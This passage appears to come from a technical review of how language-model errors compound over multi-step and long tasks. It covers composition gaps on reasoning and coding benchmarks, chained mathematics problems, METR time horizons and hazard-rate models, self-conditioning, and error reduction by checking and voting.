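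Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 3 8B, with 200 attempts per problem. Solving a pair of HumanEval problems in a shared context typically took twice as many attempts as the product of the numbers needed to solve each problem separately. For most pairs of harder competition problems, it took at least five times that product. A doubling corresponds to a horizon residual of 0.69. Llama 3 70B did much better on the same competition pairs but had similar trouble with groups of four.

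The finding that combined problems need extra attempts is more convincing than the claim that the number of attempts grows exponentially with solution length. Wolf and colleagues used the probabilities that the model assigned to reference solutions to estimate that success falls by a factor of e for every 20 tokens. Two solutions with a combined length of 200 tokens would then need about 22,000 times as many attempts, but the largest increases they measured were around twentyfold.

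The argument also assumes that writing the first solution doesn't help with the second. That is reasonable for unrelated problems, but methods of the same class share names and data. In the *ClassEval-Pro* experiment, the losses from writing methods separately were far larger than the gains.

### When correct parts give a wrong whole

Sometimes joining the parts gives the wrong result even if the model solves every part correctly. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls a composition valid if correct answers to the parts, joined by the given rule, produce the correct answer to the whole. One of the paper's rules adds long numbers in blocks of digits. For 1133 + 2244, the block sums are 11 + 22 = 33 and 33 + 44 = 77, and joining them gives the correct answer, 3377. For 1160 + 2245, the block sums are 33 and 105, and joining them gives 33105 instead of 3405.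 Both block sums are correct, but the rule doesn't carry the 1 from the second block into the first.

A programmer could make a similar mistake in the weather program by computing a median for each half of the month and averaging the two. If the readings are 1, 2 and 9 in the first half and 8, 9 and 10 in the second, the medians are 2 and 9. Their average is 5.5, but the median of all six readings is 8.5.

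Shin and colleagues separate the two sources of error. Let ε be the share of cases with at least one wrong part, ξ the share in which the rule fails even with correct parts, and ρ the share of wrong final answers. Then

|ρ − ξ| ≤ ε.

If the rule for combining parts fails in 20% of cases and at least one part is wrong in 5%, then between 15% and 25% of the final answers are wrong. Even if every part were correct, 20% would still be wrong. In one experiment, researchers repeatedly trained a small model on sums it had assembled from its own answers for separate blocks of digits. Its accuracy on longer sums rose at first and then fell. When they removed the sums with a carry between blocks, its accuracy kept improving.

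A benchmark can guard against invalid divisions of a task by running the complete reference solution, as *CodeWalk* does. A model that plans its own division has no such check, so it could correctly write every function it planned and still fail the task.

### Practice at combining

Even with a valid rule, a model that knows the parts may fail to combine them. Shin and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B on 119 individual commands for Bash, a language for controlling a computer through typed commands. They then trained it on pipelines, in which each command passes its output to the next. They left 30 of the commands out of these pipelines, but the model kept practising them individually. On new pipelines of two to six commands, it succeeded 88% of the time when all the commands had appeared in training pipelines, but 46% when none had.

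*CodeWalk* offers weaker evidence from a larger model. Training Qwen3.5-9B on single bugs raised its success on two-bug tasks from 18.3% to 42.7%. Further training that included combined tasks raised it to 52.4%, while success on single bugs rose only from 63.4% to 66.9%. The evaluation used 53 tasks across all lengths, and some of the later gain may come from the additional training overall rather than from practice at combining.

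## Do multi-step reasoning tests show the same gap?

Researchers first measured the composition gap on factual questions, not code. Press and colleagues (2022) gave models of the GPT-3 family questions that combine two facts, such as the birth year of the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*. To answer, a model needs to know that John Boyne wrote the book and that he was born in 1971. Press and colleagues measured how often a model that knew both facts still got the combined question wrong. They called this share the compositionality gap, and it didn't shrink as the models grew.

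Newer models do somewhat better. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, compared models on four kinds of two-step task. In the Llama 3 family, the gap fell from 72% for the smallest model to 39% for the largest, with no improvement from 70 to 405 billion parameters. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, had smaller gaps than ordinary models of the same generation. The gap was 31% for DeepSeek-R1 compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3, and 18% for o4-mini compared with 49% for GPT-4o.

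The advantage of writing steps out fits what researchers have found inside the models. A model that answers at once has to find both facts in a single pass through its layers. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), earlier studies found that the higher layers often don't use the intermediate fact even when the model has retrieved it. Once a model has written "John Boyne", it can look up the birth year as a separate question. When the steps aren't written out, model size may make no difference. In the controlled training experiments of *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), models of every size answered single-fact questions almost perfectly but did no better than chance on two-step questions about people who had not appeared in such questions during training.

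### Four gaps from one set of answers

Later papers report a "gap" but divide by different totals. Suppose a model attempts 100 two-step questions and, separately, their parts. It solves both parts of 80 questions. It answers 48 of those 80 correctly as a whole, along with 6 of the other 20.

| What the paper reports | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Failures among questions with both parts solved | 32 / 80 | 40% |
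| Questions with both parts solved and the whole failed, among all questions | 32 / 100 | 32% |
| Rate of solving both parts minus rate of solving the whole | 80% − 54% | 26 points |
| Failures with both parts solved, among all failures | 32 / 46 | 70% |

Press and colleagues used the calculation in the top row, which gives the strict composition gap. The subtraction in the third row gives a smaller number because the 6 questions answered correctly without getting both parts right cancel 6 of the 32 failures. The result can be zero even when a model fails many questions whose parts it knows, if it gets equally many others right by luck or another method.

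The gap also depends on the kind of question. In *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (2026), models did better on questions that joined several conditions with "and" than on questions with a single condition. An extra condition can rule out wrong answers, while adding a step to a chain gives the model another chance to make a mistake.

### Commonsense and arithmetic together

*AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 260 everyday problems that each need one commonsense choice and one arithmetic operation. In one of them, a garage contains 1 power drill, 6 hammers, 3 extension cords, 1 leaf blower and 7 screwdrivers, and the task is to work out how many items go in a weatherproof cabinet if all the electrical ones must be stored there. The commonsense part is to decide which items go in the cabinet. The arithmetic part names the drill, the cords and the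 leaf blower, so the only step left is to find the total, which is 5.

Across 16 representative models, the average rate of solving both parts separately was 80%, but the models solved only 51% of the combined problems. The gap of 29 points is a difference between two rates. Both parts had been solved in about three-quarters of the failures, which implies that models failed roughly 46% of the problems whose parts they could solve. (This conversion is approximate because it combines averages over models.)

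People did not have this difficulty. The 45 crowd workers solved both parts in 78.9% of cases and the combined problem in 82.8%. The second figure can exceed the first because different people attempted the parts and the combined problem.

The same models showed almost no gap on two older tests, MultiArith, which consists of simple arithmetic, and Bamboogle, a set of factual questions. On Bamboogle, models solved both parts 53% of the time and the whole question 52% of the time. Alazraki and colleagues call this gap negligible, but subtracting the two rates may hide some real failures. They report that more than 80% of the failures on Bamboogle involved a part the model couldn't solve. The remaining failures could amount to as much as 18% of the questions whose parts the model could solve.

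Alazraki and colleagues suggest that AgentCoMa is harder because models have rarely seen commonsense and arithmetic mixed in training and fall back on arithmetic alone. In the two models they examined internally, the neurons active on the combined problem overlapped much more with those for arithmetic than with those for commonsense. Question length explains little of the extra difficulty, since adding the irrelevant numbers to the commonsense part lowered accuracy only moderately. Extracting the final number cannot be the main problem either, because the arithmetic parts use the same method and models usually pass them.

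Part of the gap may have a simpler explanation, which is that the separate commonsense question makes the choice explicit. In the combined question, the electrical items appear only in passing and the final question is about a number, so the model has to identify the choice itself. Dividing a program into functions provides the same help in a coding benchmark. The models in the main comparison had between 3 and 141 billion parameters, and the exact gap may be different for current frontier models.

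### Failing with every intermediate answer in hand

If a model is given the correct intermediate answers and still fails a problem, neither a missing plan nor a wrong intermediate result is an obvious explanation. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, tested for such failures on 354 mathematics problems. GPT-5.4 Thinking divided each problem into milestones, which are intermediate questions with checkable answers. The evaluated model had eight attempts at each milestone separately, then eight at the full problem under each of three levels of help: none, the list of milestones, and the list with all the correct answers. A milestone or problem counted as solved if at least one of the eight attempts succeeded.

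Wang and colleagues classified a problem as a composition gap if the model solved every milestone but never solved the full problem, even with all the answers supplied. For the six models they tested, this category covered 33% to 48% of all the problems in the set. The strict composition gap, measured only on problems whose milestones the model could solve, was therefore larger.

The selection of problems raises the figure. The sample includes only problems that one model, Qwen3-8B-Base, had failed in eight attempts although it could solve all the milestones. That is a sensible way to collect cases for study, but the 33% to 48% therefore doesn't estimate how often models fail to combine steps on ordinary mathematics problems.

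Grading errors further inflate the category of apparent failures to combine steps. GPT-5.5 reviewed the problems in this category and flagged 22% to 29% of them, depending on the model, as errors in grading or answer format. For example, the checker could not read some correct answers, and some reference answers were defective. Excluding the flagged problems reduced the category to between 24% and 37%.

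Even some of the failures that the researchers judged genuine were on problems with faulty answers. Two of the researchers had examined 100 failures of one 8-billion-parameter model and labelled 18 of them genuine failures of composition. They gave these 18 problems, with all the milestone answers, to another model of the same size and graded its work by hand. It solved 16 at least once, so the milestone answers were usually enough for it to reach a solution, though perhaps not reliably. While grading, they also found defective reference answers in five of the 18 problems and a wrong milestone answer in another.

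In the one clear case that remained, the second model solved both milestones of a problem in all eight attempts, then failed the full problem eight times even when given both answers. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, solved the same problem with the same help in six of eight attempts.

The "composition gap" here means only that the listed steps were not enough to solve the problem, which is a weaker finding than the name suggests. Wang and colleagues did not test the last step of each problem separately, because its answer is essentially the final answer. If that step requires difficult mathematics of its own, a model can fail there without any special weakness in combining results. Some milestone lists also left out a step that a solver would need.

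### Facts that a model reliably knows

A model might also answer a part correctly by luck. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about the order of historical events, such as the discovery of penicillin, the moon landing, the invention of the telephone and the end of the First World War. To guard against lucky answers, it counted a question only if the model gave the right date for every event under several wordings and also answered each sub-question correctly. The residual failure rate is the share of these questions that the model still failed.

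The check removed 15% to 44% of the cases that would have counted if correct answers to the sub-questions had been enough, but failure rates were still high. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed 12% of questions about two events, 70% in the group with about four events and 81% in the group with about eight. DeepHermes-3, which was trained partly to imitate written reasoning, failed 47% of the two-event questions, while Qwen3-8B failed none. All three models were about equally accurate on individual facts, but these failure rates come from only 17 to 25 questions per model.

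The steep rise from two events to four may have causes other than a failure of composition. The two-event questions were an easy control, and all used events more than 50 years apart. The longer questions asked for a full ranking or for the events within an interval, and neither check tested whether the model could sort dates or compare them with an interval. As with the mathematics problems, the untested operation may account for many of the failures. The type of question also mattered, since with four events Qwen3-8B failed 93% of the ranking questions but only 38.5% of those that asked what came after a given event.

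These rates also come from models that had to answer after a few sentences of reasoning. When Yu and colleagues let Qwen3-8B reason at length, it solved 70% to 75% of the questions it had previously failed, and its residual failure rate stayed between 19% and 29% as the number of events rose from four to eight. They also examined 251 apparent composition failures across all models and found that 70 (28%) came from scoring or format, close to the share in the milestone study.

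To compare training methods fairly, Yu and colleagues trained copies of one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the same questions about two or four events.

| Training method | Residual failure, two events | Residual failure, four events |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 12.0% | 69.8% |
| Imitating correct answers | 19.0% | 63.8% |
| Imitating written reasoning and answers | 23.5% | 76.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.2% | 24.5% |

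In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts and is rewarded mainly for correct answers. Knowledge of the separate facts hardly changed under any method, so the large improvement came from combining the facts better. Yu and colleagues also conclude that imitating written reasoning can damage composition. The evidence for that is weaker, because the untrained model's failure rate of 69.8% is based on only 53 cases (37 failures), and a difference of seven points could easily be chance.

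The improvement also depended on length. Training on questions with two and four events lowered the failure rate on eight-event questions only from 81% to 74%. After heavier training, the rate was 36% for a copy whose training included eight-event questions and 72% for a copy trained equally heavily on questions with up to six events.

### Chains of mathematics problems

Chained problems allow a direct comparison with the product rule, because models can be scored on each problem alone and on the whole chain. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) joined pairs of grade-school math problems so that the answer to one became a number in the other. Most models solved fewer pairs than the product of their two separate success rates predicted, and the shortfall was larger for smaller models.

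*R-Horizon* (2025) extended this to longer chains. In one example, the answer to one problem is 809, and the next problem uses that answer minus 805, which is 4, as the number of hours a walk takes. A model solves the chain only if every answer is correct. The table shows results on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. The prediction is the single-problem success rate raised to the fifth power, and the last column gives the horizon residual.

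| Model and problems | One problem | Five problems, predicted | Five problems, observed | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2025 | 87.3% | 51% | 24.6% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME 2025 | 92.3% | 67% | 29.2% | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME 2024 | 93.7% | 72% | 69.2% | 0.04 |

Qwen3-235B-Thinking scores almost exactly as predicted on the 2024 problems but less than half as high as predicted on the 2025 problems, although its success rates on single problems are nearly the same for both years. A single residual therefore can't describe how well a model combines steps in general. Memorisation may explain part of the difference, because the 2024 problems had been public for longer. *R-Horizon* reports that models often solved the last problem in a chain after getting an earlier one wrong, which should be nearly impossible if they were using the earlier answer. The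 paper suggests that the models had seen the problems in training.

Most errors occurred within a problem, and relatively few came from passing numbers from one problem to the next. Models also often stopped before the end of the chain and spent more of their reasoning on early problems. On MATH500, one of the smaller models scored below the prediction even when the problems in a prompt were independent, but it did considerably worse when they depended on each other.

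More recent models show the same effect with independent problems. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, selected problems that a model had solved in all three separate attempts, then put several of them unchanged into one prompt. Claude Opus 5's accuracy per problem fell by about seven percentage points when it answered ten science questions together. This drop is separate from compounding, but compounding magnifies its effect on whole-task success. If accuracy per problem falls from 99% to 92%, the chance of getting all ten right falls from 90% to 43%.

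Li and colleagues attribute the loss to shorter reasoning. When a prompt contained k problems, the amount of reasoning per problem was roughly proportional to k^−0.54, where the exponent is the median across their models and datasets. With ten problems, each gets about 29% of the reasoning it would get alone. Models still solve the problems that need little reasoning, but they often fail those that need a lot. The prompt set no limit on reasoning length, and most responses used less than a quarter of the available space.

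The loss is sometimes small. Claude Opus 5 lost only 0.9 points with six questions per prompt on the full set of science questions, including those it couldn't reliably solve. Training on chained problems can also reduce the loss. One small model in *R-Horizon* solved about 94% of single MATH500 problems but only 11.8% of chains of eight, where the product rule predicts 59%. After reinforcement learning on chains of four, it solved 50.6% of the chains of eight, compared with a predicted 64%. After similar training on single problems instead, it solved 8.4% of them.

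Counting correct answers also becomes harder with length. On that small model's MATH500 answers, a simple rule for finding the final answers agreed with a language model's reading 96.8% of the time for two problems and 91.0% for sixteen, so *R-Horizon* used the language model. A benchmark with a strict format rule could report a composition gap that grows with length only because models stop following the format. In *When Capabilities Fail to Compose* (2026), a study of models that take audio input, one model gained 42 points on combined arithmetic questions after a change in the prompt, nearly all of it from putting its answers between the required tags.

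### Repairing wrong parts while merging

All these predictions assume that one wrong part makes the whole answer wrong, but a model that joins the parts may be able to correct them. *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a model splits a problem into parts, solves them in separate prompts and merges the solutions. The model can further split any part that is still too large. The merging prompt includes the original problem and tells the model that it can fix mistakes in the partial solutions.

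Without repair, the product rule gives the chance of success, with extra factors for splitting and merging. With repair, the chance becomes

P(whole) = a × m + (1 − a) × r,

where a is the chance that the split and all the pieces are correct, m the chance of merging correct pieces successfully, and r the chance of reaching the right answer from faulty ones. Suppose the split is sound and there are four pieces with an 80% success rate each, so that a is 41%. If m is 95% and r is zero, the method succeeds 39% of the time. If r is 50%, it succeeds 68% of the time.

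Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues observed that a model given defective sub-problems, such as a request to reverse a list that was missing, ignored them and solved the original problem directly. This kind of repair works only on problems the model can already solve without splitting, which are the ones where splitting is least useful. The paper describes an example of a successful repair but doesn't report how often repairs succeeded. It also notes that wrong partial answers often carried over into the final answer.

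Their experiments with Llama 3 70B show that splitting can help overall. When the model had to join one letter from each word in a list, splitting did better than ordinary step-by-step reasoning on long lists and worse on short ones, where the extra steps added more chances to fail than they removed. When the prompt contained examples of other tasks, the advantage began between 10 and 20 words.

A program can also do the merging. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) trained a model to write code that splits a long text, sends the pieces to separate model calls and combines the results. They trained it only on short tasks and tested it on tasks 2 to 64 times as long. Its scores on the long tasks rose along with its training scores, while the same model without the surrounding software improved less. Each call still received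 a short, familiar question, and the code could combine a thousand labels as reliably as ten. But many of these tasks repeat one operation over a long text, so they resemble a loop more than a program with many different parts.

### From reasoning to code

Gaps on factual questions with immediate answers are a poor guide to how coding agents perform, because agents write down their intermediate results and can reread them. An agent can also run its code and correct a faulty `read_readings` before starting `monthly_median`. In most of these reasoning tests, the model has nothing to run and can only reread its own argument.

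A correct function may also be more useful than a correct intermediate answer, because the program can call it to do part of the work. In a pilot by Wang and colleagues on ten programming problems, 6.5% of attempts succeeded without help, 41.2% with a list of the steps, and 88.8% with both the list and working helper functions. On 38 hard AIME problems, a model solved 2 without help, 17 with a list of the steps, and 15 with both the list and the intermediate answers. The size of the difference is uncertain because the pilot used only ten problems and the helper functions may contain most of the finished program.

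*R-Horizon* also put several independent programming problems into one prompt, and success fell more steeply than in mathematics. A model that writes three functions in one answer has to share one budget among them, so it may think less about each than if it were asked for them separately. Agents that work over many turns can spread their effort differently, so the loss may be smaller for them.

Running code is least helpful when a model has overlooked part of the request, as in AgentCoMa. Suppose the weather file also contains readings from a greenhouse, and the user asks for monthly outdoor temperatures. A model would leave out the greenhouse if asked directly which readings are from outdoors, but when asked for the whole program, it may compute the medians from every reading in the file. Its own tests would probably contain the same mistake, like the test that expected zeros for blank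 days.

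## Does the chance of error stay constant over a long task?

The formula pⁿ assumes a constant error rate, so success falls exponentially with the number of steps. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes 37% of 100-step tasks, 13% of 200-step tasks and under 1% of 500-step tasks.

People often apply this reasoning to everything a language model writes. The model produces one token at a time, each with a small chance of taking the answer off course. If that chance is 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens stays on course 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens almost never does. By this reasoning, a better model would only fail later, because any error rate above zero makes failure almost certain in a long enough answer.

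The arithmetic is correct, but n is usually much smaller than the length of the output. Most tokens leave room for choice. The variables in `monthly_median` can have almost any names, and a clumsy sentence in a model's reasoning does no harm. If only 50 of 1,000 steps matter, a model that gets each of them right 99% of the time succeeds 61% of the time. Models can also find and correct their errors, as when a coding agent fixes the cause of a crash. The argument therefore applies only to errors that matter and go uncorrected, and researchers have to measure how fast those build up over a task.

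### A half-life for agents

The best-known measurements come from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon. METR gave agents 170 tasks, mostly in software and research, and measured or estimated how long each one takes a skilled person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which a fitted curve predicts a 50% success rate. An agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours, since agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people.

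Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for how success in these data falls with length. The hazard is the chance of failing in the next moment for an agent that has not failed so far. Ord suggested that it is constant for each minute of human working time. The chance of completing a task that takes a person time t is then

S(t) = 0.5^(t / T₅₀),

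where T₅₀ is the 50% time horizon. It works like the half-life of a radioactive atom, which is as likely to decay in the next minute however long it has already lasted. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The model also converts one horizon into another. The horizon for a success rate p is

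T_p = T₅₀ × ln(p) / ln(0.5).

The multiplier is 0.32 for 80% success and 0.0145, or about 1/70, for 99%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been 19 minutes (59 × 0.32) and its 99% horizon 51 seconds. METR's own estimate for the 80% horizon was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

Ord plotted exponential curves for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well as METR's curves, which have two adjustable parameters instead of one. He did not run a formal statistical test and called the result only suggestive. He also warned that it might not carry over to other tasks, because METR's could all be scored automatically, involved no other agents and set few limits on resources. Even on METR's tasks, people's results did not fit the model. They succeeded about half the time at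 an hour and a half, which implies 6% at 12 hours under a constant hazard, but their actual rate was above 20%. They may have been better than agents at repairing mistakes, or the group may have mixed stronger and weaker people.

The agents' 80% horizons were also somewhat shorter than they would be under a constant hazard. Kwa and colleagues found them to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, while a constant hazard would make them about three times shorter.

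### Time horizons in late 2026

Horizons have since grown far beyond an hour. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model had nearly exhausted the task set, which included few very long tasks. In May, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Using new, harder tasks, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

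Human working time is an imperfect measure of length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data from 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how difficulty rises with human time. It hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so an agent can progress from 3 to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Because of how METR timed people, a hazard that is constant per human minute could therefore look uneven, or an uneven one could look constant.

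### Does the hazard fall?

By February 2026, Ord had changed his mind. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change as the task goes on:

S(t) = 0.5^((t / T₅₀)^k).

If k is 1, this is the half-life model. The hazard falls over time if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model, typically around 0.6, and 0.37 for people. Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that a constant hazard was probably wrong. The table shows the difference this makes for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

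| Human working time | Success, constant hazard | Success, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94% | 86% |
| 3 hours | 84% | 74% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 25% | 35% |
| 48 hours | 6% | 20% |

The half-life model overestimates success on tasks shorter than the horizon and underestimates it on longer ones. The difference is largest at high success rates. A constant hazard gives this agent a 99% horizon of ten minutes, while k = 0.6 gives 37 seconds.

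The real value could be far from both. METR's usual curve, the log-logistic, fits slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord notes that it gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. In a note on the limitations of its method, METR (2026) estimates that measuring them would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken. If 2% were broken, no model could reach 99% success at any length.

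Even the 80% horizon depends heavily on a few failures on the easiest tasks. In an analysis of its modelling choices, METR (2026) changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes and refitted the curve. The model's 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The curve has only two parameters, so occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten all of it. This also weakens the case for a falling hazard, because a low k would flatten the curve too.

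### Easy tasks and hard tasks

A more basic objection is that the falling hazard may come from mixing tasks, which Ord had already raised in a footnote in 2025. Suppose that an agent's hazard is constant on every task, but that half the tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of ten hours. On one-hour tasks, the agent succeeds 50% of the time on the hard ones and 93% on the easy ones, for an average of 72%. Extending 72% to ten hours with a constant hazard predicts 4%. The agent actually succeeds on 25% of ten-hour tasks, nearly all of them easy. The combined hazard appears to fall, though it doesn't fall on any single task. (This is the effect of unequal difficulty that made pooled averages misleading for tasks with several parts.)

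METR's tasks differ greatly in difficulty even when they are of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, six runs of the same task would all fail less than 2% of the time.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a curve of success against task length, however precise, cannot show whether the chance of error stays constant during a task. Any Weibull curve with k below 1 could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard, or even a rising one. The same holds for METR's log-logistic curves unless they are very steep.

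Repeated runs of the same task provide some of the missing information. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a one-hour task carry as much risk as one run of a two-hour task, so the chance that both short runs succeed should equal the chance that the long run succeeds. In the example, both are 56%. The agent would do better than this on the two-hour task if the hazard fell within tasks, and worse if it rose.

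Zhao applied this test to two sets of runs published by METR, an older one with 33 models and a newer one with 20. No model showed a clearly falling hazard. In the older set, the results for the five models with horizons above 100 minutes, including o3 and GPT-5, pointed to a rising hazard. The results from the newer set were less clear. They pointed to a rising hazard for three of the five long-horizon models that Zhao could test with the most careful method, but for none of ten when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions.

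The test assumes that runs of a task are independent once its difficulty is taken into account, and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. To read the result as a change within a task, one must also assume that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. That may well be false, since a two-hour task could be harder from the first minute. The evidence for a rising hazard is therefore modest, but Zhao's argument removes the main reason for believing that the hazard falls.

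### The same task at different lengths

Experiments that lengthen a task without changing its nature avoid much of this difficulty. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) generated tasks at controlled lengths and recorded 10,664 runs. Exponential decay fit the results better than a straight line or a sudden drop in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. This is some support for a constant error rate, but the paper didn't compare exponential decay with a gradually changing hazard, so a k of 0.8 could have been mistaken for a constant rate.

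In the other eight combinations, strong models kept near-perfect accuracy up to some critical length and then failed. Anyone who had tested them only on shorter versions of the task would have predicted success at almost any length. The type of task affected how fast the success rate fell nearly as much as the model did.

Sinha and colleagues went further by supplying both the plan and the facts in the prompt, so the model only had to carry out the steps and keep track of the result. A simple task of this kind could provide a list of words with a number for each, then name a few words at a time and ask for the running total. Although no step was harder than the one before, accuracy per step fell as the task went on.

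The error rate may rise over a long task because the text in front of the model keeps growing, or because that text contains more and more of the model's own mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues tested models at a fixed turn, with a history of fixed length and format, and varied only how many of the earlier answers were wrong. Models were more accurate when fewer were wrong, which Peng and colleagues cite as evidence that the content of a history matters as well as its length. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. Larger models were no less prone to it, but reasoning before each answer reduced it and let models carry out many more steps in a single turn.

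Self-conditioning, like errors carried over in code, does not necessarily make perfect runs rarer. Suppose a model has a 1% error rate while its history is clean and a 10% error rate after its first mistake. By step 50, its average accuracy has fallen from 99% to 95.5%, which looks like a rising hazard. But the chance of completing all 50 steps without a mistake is still 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%. This fits *FeatureArc*, where success after fully correct earlier stages showed no downward trend. Perfect runs would become rarer if a longer history made models less accurate even when it contained no mistakes. Sinha and colleagues did not attribute the whole decline in accuracy to self-conditioning.

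The effect matters more when a task allows repairs, because an agent that has made one mistake is more likely to make another while fixing it. In software, the mistake also stays in the code, so starting a fresh conversation doesn't remove it. That may be why keeping or clearing the agent's memory made almost no difference on average in ChainSWE.

### Checking and voting on small steps

If errors in the history cause further errors, one remedy is to split the task into very small steps and give each to a separate model call that receives only the information needed for that step. A check on each step can then stop most errors before they reach the next one. Without checks, a task of 1,000 necessary steps with a 1% error rate per step succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. If a check catches and repairs 90% of the errors and raises no false alarms, the error rate per step falls to 0.1% and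 the task succeeds 37% of the time, about as often as an unchecked task with 100 steps. In general, repairing a share c of the errors in a task of n steps gives it about the same success rate as an unchecked task with n(1 − c) steps.

Voting does the same without a separate checker. Several calls attempt each step independently, and the system keeps the majority answer. With three attempts and an error rate e, at least two are wrong with probability 3e² − 2e³. If e is 1%, this probability is about 0.03%, so a 1,000-step task is about as likely to succeed as a 30-step task without voting. The table assumes that errors are independent and that a step fails whenever most of its attempts are wrong.

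| Attempts per step | Error rate per step | Success, 1,000 steps | Success, 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.004% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 74% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 99% | 0.005% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 99.97% | 71% |
| 9 | 0.000001% | 99.999% | 99% |

With a fixed number of attempts per step, the chance of success still decays exponentially with the task's length. But each extra pair of attempts cuts the error rate by a factor of about 30, so the number of attempts per step has to grow only with the logarithm of the task's length. Contrary to the popular argument, an error rate above zero doesn't limit the length of a task if the system can do a little more checking as tasks get longer.

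However, independence is a strong assumption. If the model makes the same mistake every time on 0.5% of the steps, no amount of voting can raise success on 1,000 steps above 0.7%. GPT-5 failed in every run on a third of the tasks, so consistent failure is common on whole tasks, though it may be rarer on tiny steps. Voting can also lower accuracy. If a step has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 40% of the time, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time.

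Programs also complicate voting, because two correct functions rarely have identical text. A system could instead run several versions of `monthly_median` on the same files and compare their outputs, but if most versions treat blank days as zero degrees, the vote selects the wrong medians. Someone also has to divide the task into steps first, which is easy for a running total but may be the hardest part of building a program.

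### Extending a short-task rate

A constant error rate is most plausible when a longer task contains more of the same work, so success rates from short tasks extend best to tasks of this kind. METR doesn't count these as long tasks. It treats 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, and counts work as a long task only if its pieces depend on each other, as when debugging a system in which each fix reveals a new fault. A constant error rate is most doubtful for such interdependent work.

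Predicting success on a long task also requires a very precise success rate on short ones. If a model passes 99 of 100 independent steps, the 95% interval for its per-step success rate runs from about 94.6% to 99.97%. Over 100 steps, that gives a whole-task success rate anywhere from 0.4% to 97%. This range is too wide to be useful, even if the chance of error stays constant. A forecast for tasks ten or a hundred times as long therefore needs thousands of short trials, or some trials at intermediate lengths.

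Even if the rate is precise, whether the prediction is too low or too high depends on what else changes with task length. A rate averaged over easy and hard tasks predicts too little success on longer tasks of the same mix, as in the example with 4% predicted and 25% observed. The prediction is also too low if a longer run gives the agent more chances to find and fix its mistakes. It is too high if longer tasks have harder steps, if the agent reasons less about each step, or if accuracy drops suddenly beyond some length. A constant hazard probably overestimates success when used to extrapolate from a 50% horizon to the much shorter tasks that an agent should complete 99% of the time. The choice of curve matters less for small extensions. At twice the 50% horizon, the predictions from a constant hazard and from k = 0.6 differ by only ten points, which many benchmarks are too small to detect.

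## How does the scoring rule change what a benchmark reports?

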